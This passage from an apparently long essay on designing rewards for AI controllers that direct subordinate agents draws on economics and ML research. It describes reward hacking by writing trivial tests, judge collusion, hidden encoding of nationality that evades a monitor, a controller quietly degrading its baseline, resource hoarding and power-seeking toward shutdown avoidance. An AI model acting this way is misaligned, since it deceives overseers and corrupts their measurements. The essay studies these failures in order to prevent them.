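| Tool use | Each call to a tool | Needless calls and invented successes |
| Debate or verifier | Messages, often scored by an AI judge | Needless messages, or a judge that drifts along with the agents |
| Orchestration | The controller's decisions, through speedup or completion rates | Fake parallelism |
| Hybrid | A weighted mixture of the others | One term drowns out the rest |

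Zhang also lists five failures that recur in the literature: fake parallelism, free-riding, padded messages, needless tool calls and collusion with the judge. Free-riding arises when the subordinates themselves learn from a shared reward. The other four can affect a controller directly. Some projects discourage needless tool calls by rewarding a call only if the whole task succeeds. Collusion is harder to prevent. A judge and agents from the same family of models can drift together until the judge's score carries no information. One project avoided this by training its judge against Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

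The larger systems in Zhang's collection mostly use hybrid rewards, and in every case people set the weights by hand. Zhang found no method that adjusts these weights during training. Projects that use many intermediate rewards tend to report smaller improvements over their own baselines than projects that use few. Zhang suspects that extra rewards give agents more to exploit, but treats this only as a hypothesis because the projects used different tests.

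ParaManager's mixed reward can score a wrong answer as highly as a right one. It adds four terms, for accuracy, format, diversity and efficiency, each worth at most 1. The diversity term gives half a point for averaging at least 1.25 calls per round and half for using at least three different tools. These thresholds are sensible, since the controller gains nothing by exceeding them. But a right answer reached with a single tool call, within budget and in the proper format, scores 0 for diversity and 1 for each of the other terms, a total of 3. A wrong answer also scores 3 if the controller meets both diversity thresholds, stays within budget and uses the proper format.

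ParaManager still averaged 70.5% over eight benchmarks, compared with 63.4% before reinforcement learning and 66.5% when it had to make its calls one at a time. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the diversity term. After training, the controller divided its calls almost evenly among three worker models. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the models' complementary strengths, and accuracy did fall to 65.5% when only one of them was available. But a controller that ignored which model suited which subtask would also split its calls evenly, so the split alone is weak evidence that the controller chose models well.

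A better score for subordinates would measure how much each one helped. *MAS-Gate* (2026) estimates each subordinate's impact and rewards the controller with the average of these estimates plus a point for a correct final answer. The subordinates and the models that estimate impact stay fixed while the controller learns. *MAS-Gate* reports better results than rewarding accuracy alone, including on tasks unlike those in training. But the average has the same fault as the ticket example, because leaving out a subordinate with below-average impact raises the reward even if that subordinate was useful.

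Such scores are most useful when someone other than the controller defines the subtasks and the checks. When the controller defines them, a designer can still start training with the scores, as the Kimi team did, and then remove them.

### The case for weak incentives on partial measures

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom give a general argument against paying heavily for the part of a job that is easy to measure. In one of their examples, a school that pays teachers for their pupils' test scores may get better scores but less of what the tests leave out, such as curiosity and clear writing. Paying more for one task draws effort away from the others, so the best bonus may be small or even zero, however accurate the measure is.

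A simple version has two kinds of work, one measured and one not. Suppose an extra unit of measured work is worth B₁ to the employer but displaces d units of unmeasured work, each worth B₂. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, the best payment per unit of measured work is

b = B₁ − d·B₂

In the ticket example, the measured work could be passing tests and the unmeasured work could be keeping the code easy to maintain. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0.8 and each unit of measured work displaces a unit of unmeasured work, the best payment is 0.2. If maintainability is worth more than passing tests, b is negative and the employer should not pay for passed tests. If the two kinds of work do not compete, d is zero and the best payment is 1. Risk aversion would bring the best payment closer to zero, but that part of the theory is not needed for AI.

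The argument relies on workers doing some of the unmeasured work without being paid for it. The nearest equivalent in a controller is the good habits it has before reinforcement learning, such as giving subordinates complete instructions. Training on a partial measure can gradually weaken these habits. Many training methods offer some protection by penalizing a model for moving far from its starting point, but Nielsen and colleagues left this penalty out.

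A weak incentive also has to mean something different for a controller. An employer can weaken a bonus by making it smaller, but the training method used for the Conductor and ParaManager divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so halving the entire reward changes nothing. Giving one term a small weight relative to the others can limit its influence, but not if all eight attempts at a hard task fail equally badly on r_perf. The only differences left then come from the auxiliary terms, and the division scales these up to full strength, so a weight of 0.01 has almost the same effect as a weight of 1. With this method, a designer who reduces λ gradually would keep rewarding padding on the hardest tasks until λ reaches zero.

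### Rewarding the plan itself

Rewarding the controller for its plans can save a lot of computation. The Conductor's training used 200 rounds of 256 samples, so it required running at least 51,200 workflows. A judge that can evaluate a plan by reading it avoids most of that computation, and it can identify which decision was good.

Tsang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration*, train such a judge, called OrchRM, without human labels. They use the intermediate products of past runs to form pairs of plans, one better and one worse. The judge learns to give each plan a score s so that

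P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

matches the pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies many rankings of chess players. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means that A should win about 88% of the time. Training a controller on these scores used up to ten times fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than methods that run the subordinates. Using the judge to guide the choice of plans after training raised accuracy by up to 8%.

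OrchRM learns which plans tended to win in past runs. A controller trained on its scores could find plans that resemble past winners but don't work, especially if those plans differ from anything in the past runs. Occasionally running some high-scoring plans in full would show whether the scores still predicted results.

*Orchestra-o1* (2026) uses a judge with more information. For each decision, the judge receives the question, the correct answer, the subtasks so far and what an expert did at the same point. Without running any subordinates, it scores whether the decision is well formed, whether the action is valid, whether the tools and subtasks are reasonable and how good the decision is overall. However, the expert's choice can become the standard, so a controller may get little reward for finding a better plan.

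A third approach runs the subordinates but uses the results to reward individual decisions. *E³-Orch* tries several continuations after each decision. The reward is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in the same number of tries. This makes the reward cautious when there are few tries, but it can also narrow the gap between the rewards for unreliable and reliable decisions. Assuming that all success rates are equally likely beforehand, a decision that succeeds in one of four tries earns 0.78, while one that succeeds in all four earns 0.996.

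A controller's plans can also be scored in simulation. *OrchBench* (2026) evaluates plans in a deterministic simulator instead of running the workers, and confirmed that the simulator's scores reflect the quality of real orchestration. It also improved real runs by finding places where a plan failed to pass on information that a worker needed. *OrchBench* is a test, not a training reward, and a controller trained in such a simulator would be rewarded for exploiting the simulator's errors.

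### Approving one step at a time

Judging plans can also stop a controller from making its own later rewards easier to earn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step gets credit for the rewards that follow it. If a controller writes the acceptance tests for a ticket and later earns a reward when the code passes them, training favors easy tests.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting that connection. Their method, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on

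r = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. The later rewards themselves do not count. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognizes as useful.

They tested this on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were too simple, sometimes with the same expected output for every test. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The version trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward and wrote better code. The same judge scored both versions in the same way, and the only difference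 was that ordinary training also counted rewards for the code toward writing the tests. The setting was artificial, since the researchers had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had something to learn, but it closely resembles a controller that earns r_finish on subtasks it wrote itself.

The result fits the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval, so it can gain by making a bad step look good.

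Another of their experiments shows a risk of training a controller over frozen subordinates. A model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through its choice of words, and a monitor failed to notice. MONA prevented this when an AI judge rated the summaries. When the researchers instead based MONA's approval reward on a frozen model's decision after reading the summary, the hidden signals came back. The model had learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model responded to it.

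Similarly, a controller that earns its reward by running frozen subordinates may learn instructions that push them toward a high score for reasons no person reading the instructions would notice. *E³-Orch* bases its reward for each decision on such runs, but the judge in *Orchestra-o1* does not. *Orchestra-o1* uses this design to save computation, but it also meets MONA's main requirement, that approval of a step should not depend on what happens afterward.

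MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that simply returned the expected outputs. This limits MONA's use for a controller like the Conductor, which writes its whole plan in one response. The designer would have to divide planning into steps small enough for a judge to evaluate accurately, for example by having the judge approve the list of subtasks before the controller assigns them.

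The main drawback is that the controller can learn only strategies whose value the judge can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A judge would not have approved it. But the judge's foresight does not have to be perfect. In a simple grid world where an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice, the researchers added random errors to the approval. Even with large errors, the agent could behave well if training also counted rewards from a limited number of later steps, but it cheated again when training counted too many.

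Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could monitor and correct by other means. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. The method could also be used more narrowly, for a controller that writes its own subtasks and tests. The designer could rely on approval for those steps, because later rewards would encourage the controller to make the work easy, and keep an outcome reward for choosing which subordinate does the work.

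## Rewarding the controller for what it added

A reward based on the subordinates' average score depends on how good the subordinates are, how easy their work is and how well the controller directs them. Only the last is the controller's contribution, and it can have the smallest effect of the three.

Some training methods partly correct for easy work. The method used to train the Conductor compares several attempts at the same problem, so an attempt gains nothing just because the problem is easy. But if the controller can choose its agents or tickets, an attempt that picks stronger agents or easier tickets scores higher than the others, and training reinforces that choice. Human managers have a similar incentive when their pay depends on their workers' average output, and economists have measured how they respond.

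### The fruit-farm experiment

*Incentives for Managers and Inequality Among Workers* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2006; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2007) describes an experiment at a large British soft fruit producer. For the first 44 days of the 2003 peak season, a general manager and ten field managers received fixed wages. For the remaining 51 days, they could also earn a daily bonus on top of those wages. The bonus rose with the average weight of fruit that the workers in a field picked per hour, once that average passed a threshold. The farm withheld it if too much of the fruit was damaged or wrongly graded. The 197 pickers in the sample earned a piece rate per kilogram throughout. The managers knew that the farm recorded productivity, but not that they were part of an experiment.

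Productivity rose from 8.37 to 10.4 kilograms per hour, or 25%. After allowing for differences between fields, the pickers' growing experience and other factors, Bandiera and colleagues estimated that the bonus raised productivity by 21%. Two checks suggest that the bonus caused the rise. Productivity did not rise on the same date in 2004, when the managers had fixed wages all season. In 2003, the effect depended on how attainable the bonus was. The threshold for the bonus stayed the same as each field ran out of fruit, and the estimated effect fell from nearly 60% in a fresh field to nothing in an almost exhausted one.

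The general manager chose who picked each day. After the bonus began, 67 of the 197 pickers never picked again that season. They did other jobs, such as weeding, or had no work on some days. The farm needed fewer pickers because those in the fields were working faster, but the cuts fell mainly on the slowest. In 2004, every picker from the first half of the season continued into the second.

The field managers could not choose their workers, but they could choose whom to help. They assigned rows of fruit and replaced full crates, and a picker who waits five minutes in every hour for a crate loses about 8% of the hour's output. In the model that Bandiera and colleagues use, the output of worker i is

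yᵢ = (1 + k·mᵢ)·eᵢ

where eᵢ is the worker's effort, mᵢ is the attention the manager gives that worker and k is how much attention helps. A unit of attention adds k·eᵢ, so it adds most when it goes to the worker who already produces most. The data fit this prediction. The ablest pickers became faster under the bonus, while the others stayed the same or slowed down. Nobody recorded which rows or crates went to whom, however, so the evidence that managers targeted the best pickers is indirect.

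Bandiera and colleagues then estimated that if every worker had kept picking as often as before, average productivity would have risen by 7.5% to 11.1% instead of 25%. The exact figure depends on how the excluded workers would have responded. At least half of the gain therefore came from changing who did the picking.

The gap between workers widened too. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, rose by 38%. Almost all of the increase came from targeting, because the pickers left after the slowest had gone still differed widely in ability. Average hourly earnings barely changed, since the farm cut the piece rate by 23% as productivity rose. Earnings became more unequal because pickers who worked no faster than before earned less per hour, and because those whose speed improved most also got the most picking work.

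### What carries over to an AI controller

An AI controller trained on its subordinates' average score can make both of the farm managers' moves, since neither depends on human psychology. It can stop using agents that score below the average, and it can give computing power to whichever agents gain the most points from it.

On the farm, this was good for the employer. The farm had fixed the amount of fruit years earlier, when it planted the crop, and the general manager checked that the field managers cleared their fields. Without the slow pickers, the same harvest took fewer hours of work, and the farm saved far more on wages than it paid in bonuses. A controller that can decline tickets has no such constraint, and it can raise its average by leaving some of the work undone. Rewarding average scores is much safer if the designer fixes the total amount of work and checks that all of it gets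 done.

The experiment cannot show how strongly a controller would respond. Part of the farm's gain probably came from managers walking around the fields more, and there is no reason to think a controller needs a bonus to make an effort. The pickers could also work harder when a manager helped them, while a frozen subordinate only responds to what it receives. A controller could even choose to help different workers than the managers did. If extra computing power helps the weakest agent most, a controller rewarded for the average will give it to that agent. The pickers also worked independently, unlike coding agents that edit the same program, and Bandiera and colleagues expect targeting to work differently when helping one worker affects others.

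### Subtracting what a default would have achieved

A difference reward tries to isolate the controller's contribution. If G is the team's result, a is the controller's plan and a₀ is a default plan, such as giving each ticket to the next free agent, the reward is

D = G(a) − G(a₀)

Suppose a strong team scores 8 under the default plan and 8.5 under the controller's plan, while a weak team scores 4 and 6. The raw score under the controller's plan is higher with the strong team. The difference reward subtracts the default plan's score, so it is 0.5 with the strong team and 2 with the weak one.

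The idea goes back to work on large groups of learning agents. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) look for private rewards with two properties. A reward is "factored" if an agent that raises its own reward also raises the result for the whole system. It is "learnable" if it depends mostly on the agent's own actions. Giving every agent the system's total result is factored by definition, but in a large system the effect of one agent's action is hard to detect among everyone else's. A difference reward is usually easier to learn from because subtracting the default removes much of that noise. It is also factored, because the controller cannot change G(a₀), so it can raise D only by raising G(a). *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general rule that subtracting any quantity that does not depend on the agent's own move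 leaves the reward factored.

This rule matters if the controller chooses its own team. If the designer subtracts the default score of whichever team the controller picks, choosing the weak team earns 6 − 4 = 2 and choosing the strong team earns 8.5 − 8 = 0.5, although the strong team gets more done. To prevent this, the default has to include a choice of team. If the default is the strong team, choosing it still earns 0.5, but choosing the weak team earns 6 − 8 = −2.

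A difference reward does not correct faults in the score itself, so a controller that declines the hard tickets still scores higher than a default plan that attempts them all.

### COMA and Shapley values

Choosing the default can be hard, and running it costs extra computation. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both problems with a method called COMA. They train a critic, a model that predicts the team's result Q from everyone's actions. The baseline for one agent is the average prediction over all the actions it might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take them, while the other agents' actions stay fixed:

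A(a) = Q(a) − Σ π(a′)·Q(a′)

Here π(a′) is the probability that the agent would choose action a′. Suppose a controller sends a ticket to one of three agents with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their chances of fixing it are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The baseline is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.69. Choosing the first agent earns a credit of 0.21, the second −0.09 and the third −0.39.

These credits always add up to zero when weighted by how often the controller makes each choice, however good or bad the controller is. A training algorithm can therefore use COMA to determine which choices to strengthen, but a designer cannot use it to judge whether the controller is worth having, which requires a comparison with a fixed default.

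Shapley values answer a different question, which is how to divide a joint result among everyone who contributed to it. Imagine the members joining the team one at a time. A member's Shapley value is the amount by which the result rises when that member joins, averaged over every possible order. For n members,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every group that excludes member i, |S| is the size of that group and v is the result a group would achieve.

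Suppose the weak team counts as one member and the controller as another, and the controller produces nothing alone. The controller adds 0 if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, so its value is the average, 1. The team adds 4 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its value is 5. The two values add up to the actual score of 6. Difference rewards would give the controller 2 and the team 6, for a total of 8, which exceeds the score. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which treats each action in a sequence as a member, relies on the property that the credits always add up to the total result minus what would have happened with no members.

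The disadvantage of Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. Ten members form 1,024 possible groups, and the hundred subordinates that Kimi K2.5 can run form about 10³⁰. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) calls Shapley methods principled but often impractical to compute, and uses baselines that need less computation and can often be taken from existing runs. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) still uses Shapley-based credit to train teams of language models. A designer who trains only the controller does not need to divide up the whole result, so the simpler difference reward is enough.

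### When the controller can lower the default

Suppose the controller of the weak team can lower the default score from 4 to 3 without affecting the 6 that the team scores under its own plan. The controller's difference reward then rises from 2 to 3, although the team has done no more work.

A controller could do this without doing anything that looks like sabotage. It might keep useful notes to itself instead of adding them to the shared documentation, or organize the files so that they make sense only with its own instructions. If the designer then runs the default plan on the same project, the agents will do badly, and the controller will seem to have added a lot. Foerster and colleagues point out that a difference reward works because the default result does not depend on the actions of the agent being rewarded, but in this case it depends on how the controller handled the notes and files.

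The designer can prevent the controller from influencing the default by writing the default plan and running it on a copy of the project saved before the controller's first action. The run needs the same frozen subordinates and budget, and a workspace that the controller cannot change. Its score should come from the tests instead of the controller's report. If running every task twice is too expensive, the designer can run only the default plan on a random tenth of the tasks and use their average score. Those tasks should come from projects that the controller never touches.

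Using the controller's own past scores as the default creates another problem, because a good month then makes the next month's reward harder to earn. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Bandiera and colleagues considered whether the fruit pickers were working slowly to keep their piece rate high, and concluded they could not coordinate well enough to do it. A single controller would not need to coordinate with anyone to keep its scores low.

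The default also has to be a workable plan. If the designer deletes the controller's message, the subordinates receive no instructions, and almost any controller will look indispensable. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that in teams of language models, deleting an agent measures the value of its presence instead of the value of what it said, and that running more trials does not remove the error.

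Their own method, C3, replaces a message instead of deleting it. It returns to the point just before the message in a recorded run, has the same model write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the job after each one. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the other alternatives. The model that writes the alternatives stays fixed during each round of training.

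C3 also gives a controller no reason to lower later baselines. It scores each message by the final result, so the controller gets no credit for using an early message to make later alternatives worse. A designer would lose this protection by calculating a difference reward at every step, from the project's state at that step, and training the controller on the sum. The controller could then increase its reward at one step by lowering the default at the step before.

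In a team of two agents, four reruns per alternative were enough for C3 to rank messages almost as consistently as a reference that used much more compute. Its rank correlation with that reference was 0.69, compared with 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29. But the method is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, which a controller working on live websites or outside databases may not be able to guarantee. Zhang also notes that longer runs require more compute. If eight reruns per problem are spread evenly over five decisions, each decision gets fewer than two, which is too few to compare alternatives.

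### Results with language-model controllers

*COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of comparison to a controller's plan. The controller writes a structured plan that gives each agent a duty, a capacity level (which determines the model it runs on) and a list of the other agents whose output it receives. During training, the method changes one entry by replacing a specific duty with a generic one, lowering an agent's capacity by one level or removing one connection between agents. It then runs both plans and compares their rewards, which combine success on the task with savings in computation and a penalty for complicated plans. Training makes the controller more likely to write the better version of that entry. Only the text of the changed entry receives credit, so the comparison does not reward the rest of the plan for making that entry indispensable.

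Chen, Liu and colleagues added these comparisons to ordinary outcome-based training. Accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics rose by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points, and the workers used 10% to 32% fewer tokens. The larger effect on token use makes sense, since every edit makes the plan simpler or cheaper. The comparisons can show that an agent did not need its expensive model, but not that it needed a better one. The extra runs are needed only during training.

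Outcome training alone can also teach a controller to select its subordinates. Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, trained a controller, which they call the Puppeteer, to choose which agent should act at each step. Its final reward is

R = r − λC

where r is the correctness or quality of the answer, C is the cost of computation and λ sets how much cost matters. There is no default to subtract. The controller learned to rely on effective agents and drop those that added little, much as the farm's general manager did. With a pool of larger models, its average score over four benchmarks rose from 0.69 to 0.77 during training. With smaller models, it rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and scores on two of the four benchmarks fell.

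Choosing stronger models explains little of the improvement. When Dang and colleagues ran every agent in the larger pool on the same model, the average score still rose from 0.67 to 0.75. The agents then differed only in their tools and styles of reasoning, so most of the gain must have come from choosing the right kind of step at the right time. Letting the Puppeteer choose agents was also less risky than it would have been if its reward were the average of their scores. It could not decline a task, and dropping an agent raised its reward only if the final answer improved or took less computation.

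*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor* (Park, 2026), a student project at Stanford, tested whether the method of assigning credit affects reward hacking. Park trained teams of three small language models to solve coding problems together. A still smaller model, the monitor, scored their work from their conversation and code, without access to the results of the real tests. Park compared three ways of setting rewards from the monitor's scores. Under the first, every agent received the team's score. Under the second, the monitor graded each agent separately. Under the third, each agent's reward was the change in the monitor's score when Park resampled that agent's contribution and kept the others fixed. The table gives the results on new problems, with a single agent for comparison.

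| Reward | Share of problems solved | Monitor's score | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Shared team score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Separate grade for each agent | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Counterfactual credit almost eliminated the overpayment, and the teams trained with it solved the most problems. Park says separate grades made the overpayment worse. They did lead to more overpayment than the single agent had, but by the end of training the amount was level with that under the shared score.

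The monitor gave failed code an average score of 0.61, not far below the 0.73 it gave working code, which may explain the result. If it overrates any plausible answer, it will also overrate the resampled version, and subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the error.

The experiment used only one pair of models, five training runs for each method and 50 test problems, and the standard errors on the excess rewards ranged from 0.02 to 0.08. It also gave credit to members of a team that had no controller. A designer could apply the same method to a controller by resampling its plan, but the reward would still depend on the monitor's score. A plan that led agents to add impressive but empty explanations would score higher than one that did not, and the controller would get credit for the difference.

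## Charging for computing power and other shared resources

A difference reward measures what a controller added to its own team's result, but it ignores any harm the controller's choices do to other teams. A controller that takes computing power another team needs more will improve its own team's result and lower the other team's score. This is resource hoarding, which means claiming or keeping computing power, budget or subordinates that would be more useful elsewhere.

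Suppose controllers A and B each direct a team of coding agents, and the two teams share eight units of computing power. Each extra unit adds less value to a team's work than the one before. Successive units add 5, 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.2 and then nothing for A's team, and 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.2 for B's. Assume for now that the scores measure value accurately.

If the units are free and A claims first, A takes six, because even the sixth adds 0.2. A's team then produces 11.7, B's team produces 11 with the two units left, and the total is 22.7. If A took three units and B five, the teams would produce 10 and 20, for a total of 30. A's three extra units raise its team's output by 1.7 and lower B's by 9.

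### Keeping resources in reserve

A controller can also gain by holding resources that it is not using. Suppose a hard ticket has a 10% chance of arriving this afternoon, and a spare unit would be worth 5 to A if it did. Keeping the unit is worth 0.5 to A on average, so A does better by keeping it if it is not charged for the unit, even if B could use it now to produce 4. If A could get the unit back as soon as the ticket arrived, it would gain nothing by holding on to it.

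*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a much more general result about keeping options open. The result concerns an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward. Suppose two actions lead to separate sets of possible futures, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one once the states are relabeled. The action that leads to the larger set is then optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, if you reassign its rewards to the states in every possible order, at least as many of these reassignments favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

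For example, suppose a controller can either give up a coding agent for good, which leads to one lasting outcome, or keep it and choose between two others. The controller maximizes only its average reward in the long run, and the three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Keeping the agent is better in four of the six possible orders, because giving it up is better only when doing so leads to the reward of 3. If keeping the agent allowed a choice among nine outcomes, keeping it would be better in 90% of the possible orders.

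The proof covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect their main conclusions to generalize. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, which is the step that matters most for hoarding.

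In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extend the theory to trained agents. They assume that such an agent learns one of the goals consistent with its training rewards. Under some further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid being shut down when a new situation gives it the choice. A trained agent is closer to a real controller, but the proof is about shutdown and doesn't show that a controller would refuse to share a computing cluster.

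Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting itself. An agent pursues its own values, so what it would do with shuffled values tells us little about what it will do. Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how one draws the states. If a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, replaces the single state of being shut down, then by the same theorem most orders favor entering that network and never leaving. In the coding example, suppose the controller can give its agent to any of five teams, and we draw these as five separate outcomes. Giving the agent up is then best in five sevenths of the orders, although hardly anything about the situation has changed.

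This objection is especially strong for a controller, because its designer knows the reward formula and doesn't need to reason about random ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the general idea, but argues that it predicts behavior better when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A controller competing for eight units of computing power has no such chance. The theorem gives a designer a reason to look for hoarding, but the designer can predict it better by calculating what the controller earns by keeping a unit.

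### Managers who hoard talent

Human managers hoard too. They hoard talent when they try to keep an employee on their team despite knowing that the employee would be better off moving on. *Talent Hoarding in Organizations* (Haegele 2022, published in the *American Economic Review* in August 2026) studied a European manufacturer with more than 200,000 employees. The firm relied on managers to find and develop talented people, but judged those managers on their teams' performance.

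More than 3,000 managers, almost two thirds of those at the firm, answered a survey. In the American Economic Association's *When managers try to keep their best workers* (2026), an interview about the published study, Haegele reports that 75% of them said talent hoarding occurs from time to time. The questions were about managers in general, not the respondents' own behavior. Almost all (96%) said that managers have a huge effect on workers' careers, but only 36% said the firm rewarded them for developing people.

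The firm's records support the survey. Each manager gave workers a private rating for performance and a widely circulated rating for potential. Some managers consistently gave lower ratings for potential than their private performance ratings would suggest, which made their workers less visible to other departments. This gap was larger when managers had more money at stake, when their teams were smaller and when talent was harder for others to see.

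Haegele's *Supplemental Appendix* (2026) shows a similar pattern in who got to attend high-visibility training. Managers with an unusually large share of performance-related pay were about 14 percentage points more likely than those with an unusually small share to be among the third who withheld the most training. The difference between managers of small and large teams was about the same.

Workers' applications for other jobs in the firm rose by 78% when their manager was about to move and no longer had a reason to keep them. In a 2024 version of *Talent Hoarding in Organizations*, the workers who applied only because their manager was moving had a 49.1% chance of success, compared with 27.6% for the average applicant. Managers who hoarded workers had therefore been keeping some of the strongest candidates from applying.

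A controller rewarded for its team's score has the same basic incentive, since when a good subordinate moves to another team, the controller loses its contribution and the other team gains it. The size of the effect does not carry over, because coding agents don't apply for other jobs or worry about a manager's revenge. A designer can also often run a second copy of a good coding agent, which the firm could not do with its best engineer. The computing power to run the copies is still scarce, as is any knowledge of a project that one copy has built up and the others lack.

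About 68% of the managers said they would hoard less, and support their workers' careers more, if it were easier to replace the people they lost. In written comments, some complained that the firm was slow to fill vacancies or abolished the position. Haegele did not test whether easier replacement would reduce hoarding, but the same reasoning applies to the example of the spare unit. A designer who cuts a controller's next budget by whatever it returned unused gives it a reason to return nothing. If the controller can reclaim a returned unit when it needs one, it has less to lose by giving it up.

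### Setting a price for each unit

Easy replacement removes the reason to keep idle units, but A would still take six units if it could put all six to some small use. Charging for units addresses this by making the controller compare each unit's benefit with its price.

Suppose each unit costs 1.5 points of reward. A then takes three units and B takes five, because one more unit would add only 1 for either of them. Together they use all eight units and produce 30. Any price between 1 and 2 gives the same result. At 0.75, the two controllers would try to take ten units between them, and the result would depend on which claimed first.

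The designer can find a workable price without knowing either controller's gains, by raising the price when the controllers request more units than there are and lowering it when units sit idle. In Groves (1973), *Incentives in Teams*, a central manager announces a price and each part of the organization replies with the amount it would buy. In Groves's example, the production functions are simple enough that one round of replies gives the manager all the information needed to divide the resource optimally.

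With only two controllers, however, each can influence the price through its requests. If A asks for two units whatever the price, the price has to fall below 1 before B will take the other six. At 0.75, A nets 8 − 1.5 = 6.5. Asking for three units at a price of 1.5 would net it 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. Training could therefore teach A to ask for too little, which would reduce the total from 30 to 29. This is less of a problem when hundreds of controllers share a cluster, because each has little effect on the price.

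### Charging for what others lose

*Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm* (Groves and Loeb, 1979) proposes a rule that removes this reason to misstate demand. Each division of a firm reports what it could do with a shared resource, and headquarters divides the resource as if every report were true. Each division's score is its own profit minus any profit that the other divisions lose because its report changed the decision. Headquarters calculates that loss from the other divisions' reports.

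For the two controllers, this means charging A for the output B loses when A takes units. If A took none, B would use all eight and produce 21.7. The table shows what happens as A takes more.

| Units A takes | A's result | B's result | Total | Charge to A | A's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 21.5 | 26.5 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 21 | 29 | 0.7 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
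| 4 | 11 | 18 | 29 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 15 | 26.5 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 11 | 22.7 | 10.7 | 1.0 |

A earns the most by taking three units, which is also best for the designer. It cannot gain by exaggerating its needs to get a fourth unit, or by understating them to get a lower price, because its charge depends on B's gains and not on what A reports.

In every row, A's reward equals the total minus 21.7. The rule is therefore a difference reward that compares the total for both teams with what it would be if A took nothing. It includes A's effect on the other team, which a difference reward that counts only A's own team leaves out.

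The charge also adjusts to demand. If B has no work tonight, it loses nothing when A takes six units, so A pays nothing. A fixed price of 1.5 would have stopped A at three units and wasted 1.7. The price per unit can also differ between controllers. When A has three units and B has five, each pays a total of 1.7, or about 0.57 per unit for A and 0.34 for B. Groves notes that such differences are normal under this kind of rule.

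A simpler alternative is to reward both controllers with the total, as a profit-sharing firm does. Each would then want A to take three units. Groves points out that this requires less information but lets one manager's bad decisions reduce everyone's reward. According to *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, telling the truth is the best choice under the Groves rule whatever the others report, while under profit sharing it is an equilibrium, meaning that each does best by being honest if the others are. If B exaggerates under profit sharing, A may also have to exaggerate to get the units that would raise the total.

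For this rule, Groves and Loeb assume that managers know exactly what their own divisions could do with the resource and do not shirk. The assumption that they do not shirk is easier to accept for AI than for people, but a controller may not know how much a fourth unit of computing power would help. The designer can sometimes measure this by running the same tasks with different budgets, which a firm could rarely do with its divisions. Groves's version also requires that divisions affect one another only through the central decision. But two coding teams that edit the same program can damage each other's work in ways that a charge for computing power does not cover.

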